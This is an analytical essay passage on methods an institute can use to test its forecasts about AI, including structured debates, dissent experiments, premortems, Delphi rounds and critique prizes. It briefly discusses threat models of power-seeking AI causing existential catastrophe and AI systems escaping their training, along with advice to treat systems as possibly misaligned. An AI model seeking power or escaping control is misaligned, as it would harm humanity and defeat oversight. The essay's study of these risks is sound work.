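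The essay also suggests some earlier signs, such as what happens to AI research after AI systems have beaten experts on benchmarks of research skills. *AI 2027* treats some of these benchmarks as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor think high scores are weak evidence of whether AI can do the job. They expect AI to need long experience in the real world, which would limit how fast it can improve. They also say they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems start improving themselves.

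Another sign is how long AI keeps failing at simple tasks. Nobody in either group would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. But the *AI 2027* group thinks such flaws will probably be gone within ten years, and possibly within five, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to last much longer. AI's reliability in the early 2030s should therefore be better evidence for choosing between the two views than anything both groups expect before 2029.

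Agreement in an essay is hard to interpret without numbers. The groups say it is "possible" that AI will beat the best people on all the leading benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, which could mean 30% to one of them and 90% to another. Revising a text until everyone accepts it also favours phrases that people can read differently. If each person had privately written down a probability for every claim before seeing the draft, readers could have distinguished real agreement from shared wording. The groups said they were developing measures together to distinguish their two futures, which could fill this gap.

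The essay is more useful on policy. Both groups want independent auditors to evaluate AI systems during and after training, stronger protection for whistleblowers, and more technical expertise in government. Both also think people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, meaning it may not behave as its developers intend. An institute can recommend these measures without deciding which group is right, though it can't assume that people with other views would agree.

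### Whether a debate that moves nobody has failed

The XPT and the adversarial collaboration failed to persuade either side, but persuasion is a poor measure of a debate's value when nobody knows the right answer. If both groups had agreed on 5%, the organisers couldn't have told whether the participants had learned something or only grown tired of arguing. People who already know the other side's arguments may also be right not to change their minds when they hear them again.

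Most of the scholars surveyed in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* did not report a simple change of mind after working with their opponents. About 34% said that they or their opponents had updated their beliefs, 24% said that nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. Some in the last group had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did. The scholars were describing their own work, so their accounts may be too favorable. Scholars can also run new experiments together, whereas the 22 participants in the AI project could not produce new evidence about 2100.

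The lack of movement is still worrying. If the participants had regarded each other as equally good judges, most versions of the argument for deference would have required them to change their forecasts a lot, unless their first forecasts already allowed for the disagreement. Their answers about whose change of mind would matter suggest that they mostly didn't see each other as equals. They also didn't expect to be graded on a forecast for 2100, so they risked little by keeping their original forecasts.

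The adversarial collaboration did better at finding out why people disagreed. It showed that simple misunderstanding was an unlikely explanation, that differences over timing accounted for much of the dispute, and that the answers to some popular questions wouldn't change anyone's mind. The joint essay also identified questions whose answers can't help decide between the two views, and it took far fewer resources. A debate achieves little for the time it takes if it produces neither a fair summary of the other side nor a new question on which the two sides give different probabilities.

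A small institute can't often spare 22 people for eight weeks, but two colleagues who disagree can do the main calculation in an afternoon. Each writes down a few events that might happen in the next two years, how likely each event is, and what she would believe about the larger question after each outcome. If neither expects any of these events to change her belief much, more news of that kind won't settle their argument.

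These answers are forecasts of how people will change their minds, and they may be wrong. Yael's answers in 2023 imply that her estimate should fall to 19.4% if evaluators haven't found the dangerous abilities by the end of 2030. If they haven't, someone can ask her in 2031 whether her estimate fell to that level.

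## Experiments on dissent and red-teaming in groups

Structured debates bring in people who openly disagree. But an institute may already employ someone who knows a fact that should change her colleagues' minds and never mentions it, or mentions it once before the conversation moves on. Psychologists have studied this problem since the 1980s with puzzles called hidden profiles, in which a group can find the best answer only by combining facts that different members hold.

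### How groups miss what one member knows

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C had four of each. When every member read all the information about the candidates, 83% of the groups chose A.

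Other groups had the same information between them, but each member saw all four of A's bad points and only two of his good ones. In one version, which favoured B, each member also saw all of B's good points and only one of his bad ones. The members could have rebuilt the full profiles by telling each other what they had read, and Stasser and Titus had warned them that their information might differ. Only 18% of these groups chose A, when picking at random would have given 33%. In the version that favoured B, 61% of members preferred him before the discussion and 75% did afterwards. All seven groups that chose A included at least two people who already preferred him, so it's doubtful that any group discovered his merits by talking.

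Simple arithmetic explains part of this. If each member who knows a fact has a probability p of mentioning it, and n members know it, the chance that it comes up is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each of four members has a 30% chance of mentioning a fact they know, a fact that all four know comes up 76% of the time, and a fact that only one knows comes up 30% of the time. People also tend to bring up facts that support what they already prefer. At an institute, everyone may have read the same benchmark results, while only the one person who used to work in a hospital knows why hospitals are slow to adopt software.

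Stasser and Titus expected disagreement to help, so in another version they gave half of each group information favouring B and the other half information favouring C, but this didn't help. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues tested the idea again in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006), with 135 three-person groups choosing among four job candidates, and found that disagreement did help.

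| | Groups | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| **Stasser and Titus** | | |
| Everyone had all the information | 18 | 83% |
| Information favoured B | 21 | 24% |
| Information split members between B and C | 17 | 12% |
| **Schulz-Hardt and colleagues** | | |
| Everyone had all the information | 19 | 100% |
| All members preferred the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| Members disagreed, and all were wrong | 46 | 26% |
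| Members disagreed, and at least one was right | 42 | 62% |

Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes and brought up 71% of the available information, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for groups that agreed. One group that agreed mentioned no facts and just compared preferences and chose. A single dissenter helped about as much as a three-way split.

The benefit of a dissenter who is also wrong is less certain. The gap between 7% and 26% was barely statistically significant, and the real difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 35 percentage points. Even 26% is no better than picking at random among four candidates, though these groups had started with information that pointed them away from the right one. People also weren't assigned to groups completely at random. The larger gain came from having someone who already favoured the right answer, and an institute can't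 know in advance who that is.

Discussing facts that some members don't know helps a group more than talking for longer. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked groups of three which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award, and found that the quality of their decisions depended only on how much unshared information they discussed. Sharing these facts may still not be enough, because people judge new facts by what they already prefer. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003) showed that individuals who had formed a preference from partial information often kept it after they received all the facts.

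Colleagues who know each other well may be good at sharing facts, even if they have similar views. *Group composition and decision making*, by Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale, describes an experiment in which small groups were given a detective task. When every member had all the clues, groups of strangers were the most likely to name the right suspect. When members held different clues, groups that included people who knew each other did better, because they pooled what they knew, while strangers tended only to add up their opinions.

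In all these puzzles, the combined facts reveal the answer. This is rarely true of forecasts about AI, so the experiments are better evidence about how groups lose information than about how much accuracy an institute would gain by sharing it.

### Assigned critics and real dissenters

If nobody on the staff disagrees with a plan, a manager can ask someone to act as devil's advocate and criticise it, whether or not she believes the criticism. In dialectical inquiry, someone builds a full alternative plan from opposite assumptions. Most early experiments compared these methods with giving people an expert's recommendation.

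According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of the experiments found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who weren't. *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, by Valacich and Schwenk, also reports that both methods had beaten expert recommendations in past research. In 1980 Schwenk and Richard Cosier compared the methods by how accurately people made predictions in a business exercise. But an exercise with a built-in answer is easier to score than a forecast about the world. Devil's advocacy also makes a discussion more orderly, and Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out that this structure, rather than the disagreement, might explain the better decisions.

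Devil's advocacy also worked on a hidden profile in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, where groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed the problem freely. They also had more personal friction, which could make it harder to carry out their decisions. Similar experiments suggest that the benefit may shrink when the members' starting information points more strongly to the wrong answer, which is when a group most needs help.

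A role-played critic seems less useful than a real one. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues about how much compensation to award in a legal case. Each participant read arguments written by the experimenters, which she thought came from three other people. Two of them agreed with her that compensation should be low. In some conditions the third argued for high compensation, either because he believed in it or because the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate, and his arguments were word for word the same in both cases.

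Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a devil's advocate mainly thought of further support for their original position, so the exercise may have made them more confident without making them think harder about the alternative. This is a worrying result for an institute that assumes assigning a critic is enough.

That experiment measured thoughts rather than decisions. In a follow-up, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Brown and Rogers counted the solutions people proposed and rated their quality. They compared an authentic dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion nobody knew, one known to agree with the assigned position and one known to disagree with it. The authentic dissenter did better than all three. Even an advocate who believed her position was less effective when people knew it had been assigned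 to her.

In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that people can't really argue with someone who is only pretending to disagree. She also says that a challenge can free others to speak even when the challenger is wrong, which is consistent with the finding that disagreement seemed to help even in the groups where everyone was wrong.

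Schwenk and Nemeth could both be right, since he mostly compared assigned critics with no critic, and she compared them with people who really disagreed. An institute should ask someone who actually doubts its view, perhaps from outside, and use a devil's advocate only when it can't find one. But De Dreu and Weingart combined studies of working teams and found that teams with more conflict about their tasks generally performed worse. Those studies are correlational, so bad results may have caused some of the conflict.

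### Considering the opposite

A researcher can also try to supply the disagreement herself. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) tested this in two experiments with 150 participants in total.

In one experiment, people with strong opinions about the death penalty read two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. People usually find fault with whichever study contradicts their view, so some participants were told to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Others had to ask themselves at each step whether they would have rated the study's methods the same way if it had found the opposite. In a second experiment, people chose questions to find out whether somebody had a certain personality.

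Asking people to consider the opposite reduced bias more than telling them to be fair did, probably because biased people usually think they are already being fair, so the instruction gives them nothing new to do. Staff who read that AI had failed to speed up a group of programmers could ask whether they would have accepted the same sample and tasks if the study had found a large speed-up.

These experiments measured how people judged evidence, not how well they forecast. Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig came closer to testing forecasting in 2009, when they asked students to estimate the dates of historical events, then to assume that their first answer was wrong, think of reasons why and guess again. Averaging a student's two guesses improved accuracy more than averaging two guesses made without these instructions. The gain was small, and history questions test recall rather than foresight,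 but the exercise takes only a few minutes.

### What the premortem's 30% measures

A premortem applies a similar idea to a whole plan. The psychologist Gary Klein described it in a 2007 article for managers, and Collins sets out his steps in *The premortem*. A leader briefs the team on the plan, then announces that it has failed spectacularly. Each person privately writes down every reason she can think of for the failure, including those she would normally be too polite to mention. They take turns reading out one reason at a time until the list is complete, and the project manager uses the list to strengthen the plan.

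Klein supported the method with a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. He wrote that imagining an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". Many people have since repeated the figure, but Collins checked the study and found that people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons than people who considered that it might happen. Mitchell and colleagues didn't assess whether the reasons were any good, and extra reasons don't help a team if they are far-fetched.

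The main experiment on the premortem itself, reported in *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence* (Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, 2010), measured 178 students' confidence in a plan for locking down a university during a flu outbreak. The premortem lowered confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or only cons, did. *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) found a similar drop among 53 students who assessed a plan for responding to a computer security breach. Its second experiment, with 43 students, found no clear difference between doing the exercise alone and doing it in a group, although a sample that small could easily miss one.

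Lowering confidence helps only people who were overconfident. If a forecaster moves from 80% to 65% after a premortem, her expected Brier score improves by about 0.04 if such events happen 60% of the time, but worsens by about 0.02 if they happen 80% of the time. None of these experiments shows which case is more common, and experts' forecasts about AI benchmarks have often been too low.

Collins also describes a 2016 experiment by Gallop and colleagues that better tests the reasons themselves. In it, 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, in teams of four to six, had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo. The plan came from a real project, so senior faculty could check the teams' lists against what had gone wrong. Teams that did a premortem found more risks that were both creative and plausible than teams that brainstormed, and more of the serious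 surprises that the original project had missed. The result is encouraging, but the experiment involved only about 20 teams and one engineering project.

Premortems can also direct people's attention to the wrong causes. In *Problems with Premortems*, Gandhi (2021) reports four studies with 2,345 participants, most of whom predicted basketball playoffs or fantasy football results. Imagining failure lowered their confidence, especially compared with imagining success. But they blamed more of the imagined failure on things outside their control, such as luck or the weather, and were no more likely to do extra research or revise their predictions. Forecasters at an institute might similarly blame a failed forecast on a war or a financial crisis instead of asking whether their model of AI progress is wrong.

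### Scoring evidence against rival explanations

Richards Heuer, who worked at the CIA, developed Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) to keep intelligence analysts from settling on one explanation too early. The analyst lists the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, marks whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each explanation, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it.

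Listing several explanations seems sensible, but the marks can discard much of the information in the evidence. If three independent pieces of evidence each had a 60% chance of appearing under one explanation and a 30% chance under another, an analyst might mark all three as consistent with both. The table would show a tie, although together the three pieces favour the first explanation by 8 to 1.

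David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami tested Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) in 2018 on 50 intelligence analysts. Half had recently been trained in ACH and used it, while the others used whatever approach they liked. The analysts had to estimate how likely a person was to belong to each of four groups, given how common each group was and some evidence about him, so the researchers could calculate the correct probabilities. The ACH group was better at judging how useful each piece of information was, but its final probabilities were slightly less accurate than the other group's.

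Simple statistics helped much more. When the researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, then averaged them across analysts, the average error fell by 61%. In another analysis, published in 2019, Dhami, Ian Belton and Mandel looked at how 50 analysts reasoned. Those trained in ACH didn't follow all its steps, and there was mixed evidence that it reduced their confirmation bias. In 2020, Karvetski, Mandel and Daniel Irwin again found that ACH didn't improve accuracy, while adjusting and averaging people's probabilities did.

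These experiments used artificial problems in which the explanations were given, so they don't show whether ACH helps people think of explanations they would otherwise have missed, which is the help an institute in an epistemic bubble most needs. But they are a good reason not to turn the number of ticks in a table into a probability. An institute could keep the table and write in each cell how likely the evidence would be if that explanation were true.

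### Anonymous rounds of estimates

Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to use a group's knowledge without the pressure of a meeting. Participants send their estimates to a coordinator, who returns a summary without names, often with some of the reasons. They then revise their estimates, and the coordinator repeats the process until the answers stop changing much. This lets participants disagree with the director or change their minds without having to say so in public.

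Unlike most research on the premortem, many experiments on Delphi compared estimates with true answers. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed them in 1999. Delphi was more accurate than a simple average of separate estimates in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. It was more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five comparisons and less accurate in one, also with two ties. These counts don't show how large the gains were. Many of the participants were students. Many of the questions had answers in an almanac, so only some of the studies tested real forecasts.

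Andreas Graefe and Scott Armstrong found smaller differences in 2011. They had 227 people answer ten factual questions, with percentages as answers, using Delphi, face-to-face meetings or two other methods. Overall, the methods did not differ significantly in accuracy. Delphi was better than meetings on two questions and equally good on the other eight, and more accurate than a simple average of people's first estimates. They gave nobody information that the others lacked, so the study couldn't test whether Delphi brings out facts that only one person knows.

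The coordinator's choice of feedback probably matters. If participants see only the group's median, the easiest response is to move towards it, whether or not it is right. In one of their own experiments, Rowe and Wright found that people who saw others' reasons changed their forecasts less often than people who saw only numbers, but the changes they did make tended to improve accuracy. This supports sending participants each other's reasons, especially those of the people furthest from the median.

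Delphi has better evidence of improving accuracy than the premortem. For real forecasts about the next year, the evidence is stronger still for teams that share their reasons openly, as those in Tetlock's forecasting tournament did. The premortem is therefore mainly useful to the institute for generating objections, which anonymous estimates can then help it weigh.

### Testing a forecast about coding

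An institute might want to test its belief that "AI will automate most coding by 2028". People could agree with this sentence but mean different things by it, since AI might write most lines of code while people still do most of the work of deciding what to build and checking it. The staff first need a question with a checkable answer, such as "On 31 December 2028, at the median company on a list of 20, will AI systems complete at least half of all programming tasks without a person rewriting the code?" They choose the companies and agree on how to count tasks before anyone makes a forecast.

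They also recruit a few people outside their usual circle. Everyone privately sends the coordinator a probability and two or three reasons before the premortem can influence their answers. The premortem then takes about an hour.

1. The coordinator announces that it is January 2029 and the answer was no. Everyone spends ten minutes alone writing down why. Perhaps AI handled new projects well but failed on old, badly documented systems, or customers demanded human checks after a series of security failures.
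2. The coordinator then says that the answer was yes, and that AI had passed the threshold by the middle of 2027. Everyone explains this too, because the forecast could be wrong by being too cautious.
3. For each outcome, everyone adds at least one mistake in the institute's own reasoning, such as treating benchmark scores as evidence about whole jobs. This makes it harder to blame everything on bad luck.
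4. People take turns reading out one reason each until there are none left. The coordinator speaks last and records the reasons without names.
5. The group picks two or three reasons that somebody can check within a few weeks, and decides who will do it.

The coordinator then sends everyone the range and median of the first estimates, along with the reasons from both exercises, again without names. The table uses made-up numbers to show how the estimates might change.

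| Participant | Main reason | First estimate | Second estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff member 1 | Task lengths are growing quickly | 85% | 75% |
| Staff member 2 | AI companies already rely on AI for coding | 80% | 70% |
| Staff member 3 | Falling costs will drive adoption | 80% | 60% |
| Staff member 4 | AI will soon test its own code | 75% | 70% |
| Economist | Firms reorganise slowly | 50% | 50% |
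| Engineering manager at a bank | Rules require a person to approve and often rewrite each change | 35% | 40% |
| Sceptical computer scientist | AI is unreliable on unfamiliar systems | 15% | 20% |

The median falls from 75% to 60%. Most of the change comes from the staff, who hadn't known about the bank's rules. Somebody should check whether other companies on the list have similar rules, since one bank may not be typical. If most do, the coordinator can run a third round with that information. If the estimates hardly change after that, further rounds would probably only encourage people to agree just to finish.

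The institute should publish the range from 20% to 75% along with the median. To test whether the procedure helps, it could use premortems on a random half of its questions and compare the scores, since one resolved question isn't enough to tell. If a premortem typically moves a forecast by only five percentage points, the test would again need more than a thousand independent questions, so several institutes would have to run it and combine their results.

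## Prizes, reviews and red-team units that ask outsiders to find errors

A few outsiders can test one forecast in an afternoon. Some funders have gone further and offered money to anyone who could show that the beliefs behind their grants were wrong. The largest offer came in September 2022 from the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that depended on the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Beckstead, who ran the fund, conceded in *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* that all its concern with AI might be "a misguided sideshow". He wanted to find out quickly because the answer would affect hundreds of millions of dollars in grants.

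### Paying critics to move a probability

Beckstead published three of his probabilities and offered $500,000 for new analysis that moved any of them to a threshold. The table also shows the likelihood ratio, which is the factor by which a winning argument would have to multiply the odds.

| Claim | Beckstead's probability | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, loss of control over it ruins humanity's future | 15% | 7% (odds divided by 2.3) | 35% (odds multiplied by 3.1) |
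| AGI arrives by 2043 | 20% | 10% (divided by 2.3) | 45% (multiplied by 3.3) |
| AGI arrives by 2100 | 60% | 30% (divided by 3.5) | None |

Moving either of the first two below 3% or above 75% would earn $1.5 million. For the risk of losing control, this required dividing the odds by 5.7 or multiplying them by 17. To earn the same money, a critic who thought the fund was too relaxed therefore needed evidence about three times as strong as one who thought it was too worried. Beckstead may have had good reasons for these thresholds, since he wanted changes large enough to affect grants, but an institute that copies the design should check the odds as well as the percentages.

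Readers soon noticed that some useful criticisms couldn't win a large prize. Beckstead had said that the fund might be right about AI in general but focusing on the wrong part of the problem, which none of the three probabilities measured. One reader suggested that a tenfold change in the fund's estimate of how much money the problem needed would be easier to achieve than a tenfold change in its estimate of the risk, and could matter just as much for grants. Beckstead replied that he had preferred to start with something the fund could judge relatively cleanly.

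Another reader worried that critics would attack arguments the fund didn't rely on, and that the fund would then treat an unclaimed prize as strong evidence that it was right. Suppose the prize has a 30% chance of attracting a convincing argument if the fund is badly wrong, and a 5% chance if it's roughly right. The prize would then go unclaimed 70% of the time in the first case and 95% in the second, so an unclaimed prize favours the fund by less than 1.4 to 1.

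FTX filed for bankruptcy in November, the fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead wrote that the prizes would very probably never be paid. He had intended them partly as a test of the common claim that experts could easily explain what is wrong with speculation about AI but can't be bothered to, and that test was never finished.

### Judges who hold the belief under attack

Open Philanthropy then ran its own contest, partly so that people who had started entries for the Future Fund wouldn't waste their work. *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023) offered $225,000 for six essays on either the chance of AGI by 2043 or the risk of catastrophe if it arrived by 2070. The judges, an anonymous panel of staff, put the first probability between about 10% and 45% and the second between about 5% and 50%. Essays didn't have to move these probabilities past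 a set threshold to win. Judges gave two-thirds of the weight to whether an essay changed their beliefs, and the rest to whether it clarified the concepts.

The contest drew 135 entries. Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* reports that one first prize went to three authors who argued that financial markets aren't pricing in transformative AI within 30 years. Another went to Quintin Pope, who argued that human evolution provides no evidence that AI systems will suddenly become much more capable and escape their training. Open Philanthropy also paid the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000 for its write-up of the XPT, which Schukraft called the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's view of AI.

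Readers asked how much the judges had changed their minds, and about what. Schukraft replied in the comments on Open Philanthropy's announcement that the winning entries hadn't collectively moved the judges' views "a ton", but he gave no figures. The judges must have had some idea of how far each essay had moved them, because that was the main criterion. They could have published their probabilities from before and after with very little effort.

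Eliezer Yudkowsky later made a more serious complaint in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025). He argued that anyone could have predicted that the money would go to people who expected AI later or thought it less dangerous, and that the truth lay in the opposite direction. Schukraft had already accepted that the winners were more sceptical of the risk than the judges, and said this was unsurprising in a contest that looked for challenges. But someone who expects AGI sooner than the judges do is also challenging them.

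The fact that all six winners were sceptical doesn't prove bias on its own, because nobody has published how many entries argued each way. If half the entries had been sceptical and the judges had chosen at random, the chance of six sceptical winners would have been less than 2%. If 80% had been sceptical, the chance would have been about 26%. Yudkowsky's point about timelines has held up well. Holden Karnofsky, who had led Open Philanthropy's work on AI, said in the same discussion that he now put more than 50% on transformative AI by about 2031, whereas in 2021 he had put 50% on it by 2060. No comparable evidence has settled who was right about the risk.

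### Separating persuasion from correctness

Before the contest, the philosopher David Thorstad had asked for outside judges, arguing that groups of like-minded people who choose each other are prone to groupthink. He thought a funder would normally put one or two of its own people on such a panel and fill the rest with leading researchers. Schukraft shared the worry, and expected that the staff might miss an excellent point from someone with a very different worldview because they wouldn't know the conventions of that person's field. But he thought an outsider couldn't easily say what would change the staff's minds.

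Another commenter, Larks, added that an outside judge might reward arguments that Open Philanthropy found unconvincing, which would not help the funder. David Mathers replied that the funder could commit in advance to act on the judgment of a diverse group instead of its own.

The two sides were partly arguing about different things. Only the staff can report whether an essay changed their minds, but they are badly placed to judge whether it should have. An institute could have its staff award one prize for essays that changed their minds, and have outsiders award another for essays that should have. When the two panels disagree about an essay, the staff have a specific argument to re-examine.

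The Future Fund's rules came close to this. If the fund refused an entrant a large prize, a panel of superforecasters chosen by the company Good Judgment could still trigger a payment of $200,000 or more. Beckstead acknowledged that entrants might reasonably doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars in this area would admit to a mistake. He described the panel as a lay jury, since superforecasters had only proved themselves on short-range questions. They also underestimated AI progress in the XPT by more than the experts did, so the panel might have confirmed some of the fund's errors.

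Anthony DiGiovanni helped judge the Cluelessness Critiques Competition of 2026, which invited criticism of his own work. He argues that people who want to do the most good for everyone, including in the far future, have no justified way to prefer one action to another, because they are unaware of too much that will decide the outcome. Aldred (2026), in *Results Cluelessness Critiques Competition*, reports that the competition received 76 essays. The first-place essay won $2,500, and two second-place essays won $1,500 each. DiGiovanni and two other judges withheld a further prize of up to $50,000 because no essay had significantly changed their minds.

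An author who helps decide that no critic has refuted him has a conflict of interest. But the judges explained their decisions much more fully than Open Philanthropy's had. The first-prize essay tried to rule out actions that aren't best under any reasonable set of probabilities. One judge called this "a really neat argument" but said it hadn't persuaded him, because an action can be best under one set of probabilities and terrible under another, so passing the test is weak support. Readers can check that reasoning. DiGiovanni also said that a different essay had moved him towards one way of setting aside consequences nobody can assess, but the large prize required a bigger change.

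Critics could also find out which claims to attack. In *AMA* (Tremlett and DiGiovanni, 2026), DiGiovanni answered entrants' questions weeks before the essays appeared. Ben West asked whether the argument mainly relied on the claim that nobody has yet developed a good enough theory of long-run effects, that nobody could ever test one, or that any theory would miss some relevant considerations. DiGiovanni said it was mostly the first. Answering such questions takes little effort and addresses the earlier worry that the Future Fund's critics would miss its real reasons.

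One of the winners, Magnus Vinding, entered under a pseudonym because he had dealt with all three judges before and thought blind review would be fairer. Aldred admits he hadn't thought of this. Other contests could hide entrants' names by default, though judges may still recognise a style or a favourite argument. In a comment on Open Philanthropy's first announcement of its contest, Michael Cohen proposed that anonymous reviewers send their objections to entrants, who could reply before the final decision. This would help most when a judge rejects an essay because she has misread it.

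### Corrections that moved money

GiveWell, which recommends charities by estimating how much good they do per dollar, made a narrower request in its 2022 Change Our Mind Contest, inviting critiques of its existing cost-effectiveness calculations. A GiveWell staff member explained in *Announcing the Change Our Mind Contest for critiques of our cost-effectiveness analyses* (2022) that such critiques would be fairly easy to evaluate and likely to affect upcoming grants.

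GiveWell received 49 eligible entries to its contest, paid $20,000 to each of two winners and $5,000 to each of eight runners-up, and gave everyone else $500. A researcher read all the entries, picked out 100 separate suggestions, and recorded whether GiveWell would do more work on each and how urgent that work was. GiveWell expected the contest to shift some money between programmes but not to add or remove any recommended charity.

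Matthew Romer and Paul Romer Present shared first prize in GiveWell's Change Our Mind contest for recalculating the benefits of cleaning drinking water. *GiveWell's Change Our Mind contest and water quality interventions*, a statistician's account of their work, says they found effects 10% to 20% smaller in some cases. GiveWell accepted some of their changes, rejected others and expected its estimate for one water programme to change by 5% to 10%.

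The other winner, Noah Haber, criticised the method itself. If GiveWell picks the programmes with the highest estimates, it will tend to pick those whose estimates are too high by chance, especially when the estimates are very uncertain. If ten programmes each do 10 units of good per dollar and the estimates have a standard deviation of 3, the highest estimate will average about 14.6. An institute that picks projects by their estimated importance has the same problem. Haber wanted GiveWell to model its uncertainty fully and rank programmes by a cautious figure, such as the value each had an 80% chance of exceeding.

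A year later, GiveWell accepted part of this in *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*. It promised ranges for the main inputs and admitted that it had trusted some noisy data, such as figures on mosquitoes' resistance to insecticide. It refused to rank programmes by the cautious figure, because staff already cut doubtful inputs heavily and would be correcting for the same uncertainty twice. For example, they reduce the measured effect of deworming on children's later income by 87%. GiveWell also conceded that it would probably never know whose approach was better, since nobody observes the true values. It was slow to publish the ranges for its final estimates, and acknowledged the delay only after an outsider asked where they were.

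The largest correction came from people who hadn't entered the contest. Three researchers at the Happier Lives Institute had argued that the benefits of deworming probably fade over time, while GiveWell's model held them constant. GiveWell expected to lower its estimate by 10% to 30% as a result, and thought the change would have influenced $2 million to $8 million in past funding. It paid the institute $20,000 and credited the critique with helping to inspire the contest.

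In 2023 GiveWell staff red-teamed the organisation's analyses of its four top charities and found four mistakes and ten areas that needed more work. *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* estimates that, out of roughly $340 million in grants the following year, the exercise led to about $37 million that GiveWell wouldn't otherwise have granted and prevented about $20 million. These estimates could be well off, because they depend on GiveWell's judgement of what it would have done without the exercise, but hardly any other organisation has tried to measure this. The result also shows that insiders can find a lot when they have time to look and clear calculations to check.

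GiveWell has since tried using AI models to critique its research. *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025) reports that this produced several points worth investigating across six areas. One was that better housing might explain some of the fall in deaths that GiveWell attributes to bed nets.

### Reviewers who publish their own numbers

Open Philanthropy had earlier asked for criticism by commissioning reviews. In 2021 Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher on its staff, wrote a long report on whether power-seeking AI systems could cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He split the argument into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

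| Premise | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| People can build highly capable AI systems that plan and understand their situation | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than ones that seek power but look attractive | 40% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
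| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%, but small disagreements about the premises change it a lot. Someone whose probability for each of the first five premises is ten percentage points higher gets 12%, and someone whose probabilities are ten points lower gets 1.8%.

Carlsmith published the reviews with the reviewers' own probabilities, which varied enormously. Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put the overall risk above 77%. Kokotajlo, who later led *AI 2027*, put it at about 65%. Several others gave figures between 0.5% and 12%, and Thorstad gave 0.00002%. Open Philanthropy later had 21 superforecasters assess the report, and their median was about 1%.

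Yudkowsky thinks that the report's structure produced its low number. He calls this the multiple-stage fallacy, in which an author divides an event into many steps, gives each a moderate probability without fully imagining that the earlier steps have happened, and multiplies the probabilities to get a small number. This can happen, and checking the multiplication can't rule it out. However, a list of premises lets two people see which ones they disagree about, which a single percentage doesn't.

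Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10% in 2022, but his brief note about the change didn't attribute it to the reviews. Beckstead, who relied on the report for his own probability, said the reviews had been helpful to varying degrees but wouldn't have won a large prize. They are still useful because future readers can see what about eleven informed people thought of each step, rather than relying on the author's account of how well his argument held up.

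### An uninvited check of a forecasting model

In June 2025 the blogger titotal, who had also helped to correct the LEAP report, published a long, unsolicited critique of the model that *AI 2027* used to forecast when an AI system would be able to code better than the best people. The model's code was public, so titotal could run it instead of relying on a description.

One objection was to a version of the model in which the length of tasks that AI can do keeps doubling, and each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months, then n doublings take

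10T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ).

However large n becomes, the total time never exceeds 10T. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, AI can do tasks of unlimited length within 45 months. What AI can do today hardly affects this result. Twenty doublings take 39.5 months and thirty take 43.1, so starting with tasks a thousand times shorter would add less than four months. If every doubling took 4.5 months, it would add 45. The forecast is therefore mostly a result of the assumed shape of the curve.

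titotal also objected to how the model treated AI's help with AI research. It assumed that this help grows steadily, and running the assumption backwards implied slower progress in earlier years than the data showed. A third complaint was that a graph the authors had circulated showed a curve their model hadn't produced. This mattered later, since how far AI had fallen behind *AI 2027* turned out to depend on which curve people compared it with.

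Eli Lifland replied for the authors. He accepted several of the criticisms, including those about past progress and the graph, and the group corrected its write-up. He still defended the accelerating curve, arguing that an AI may need fewer new skills to go from one-month tasks to two-month tasks than from one minute to two, and that a system that outperforms people at tasks of every length has in effect no limit on task length. titotal thought this intuition far too weak to support a precise equation. Lifland also thought such a rough model was worth publicising because it was better than unstated guesses, while titotal feared that readers would mistake it for rigorous research and plan their lives around it.

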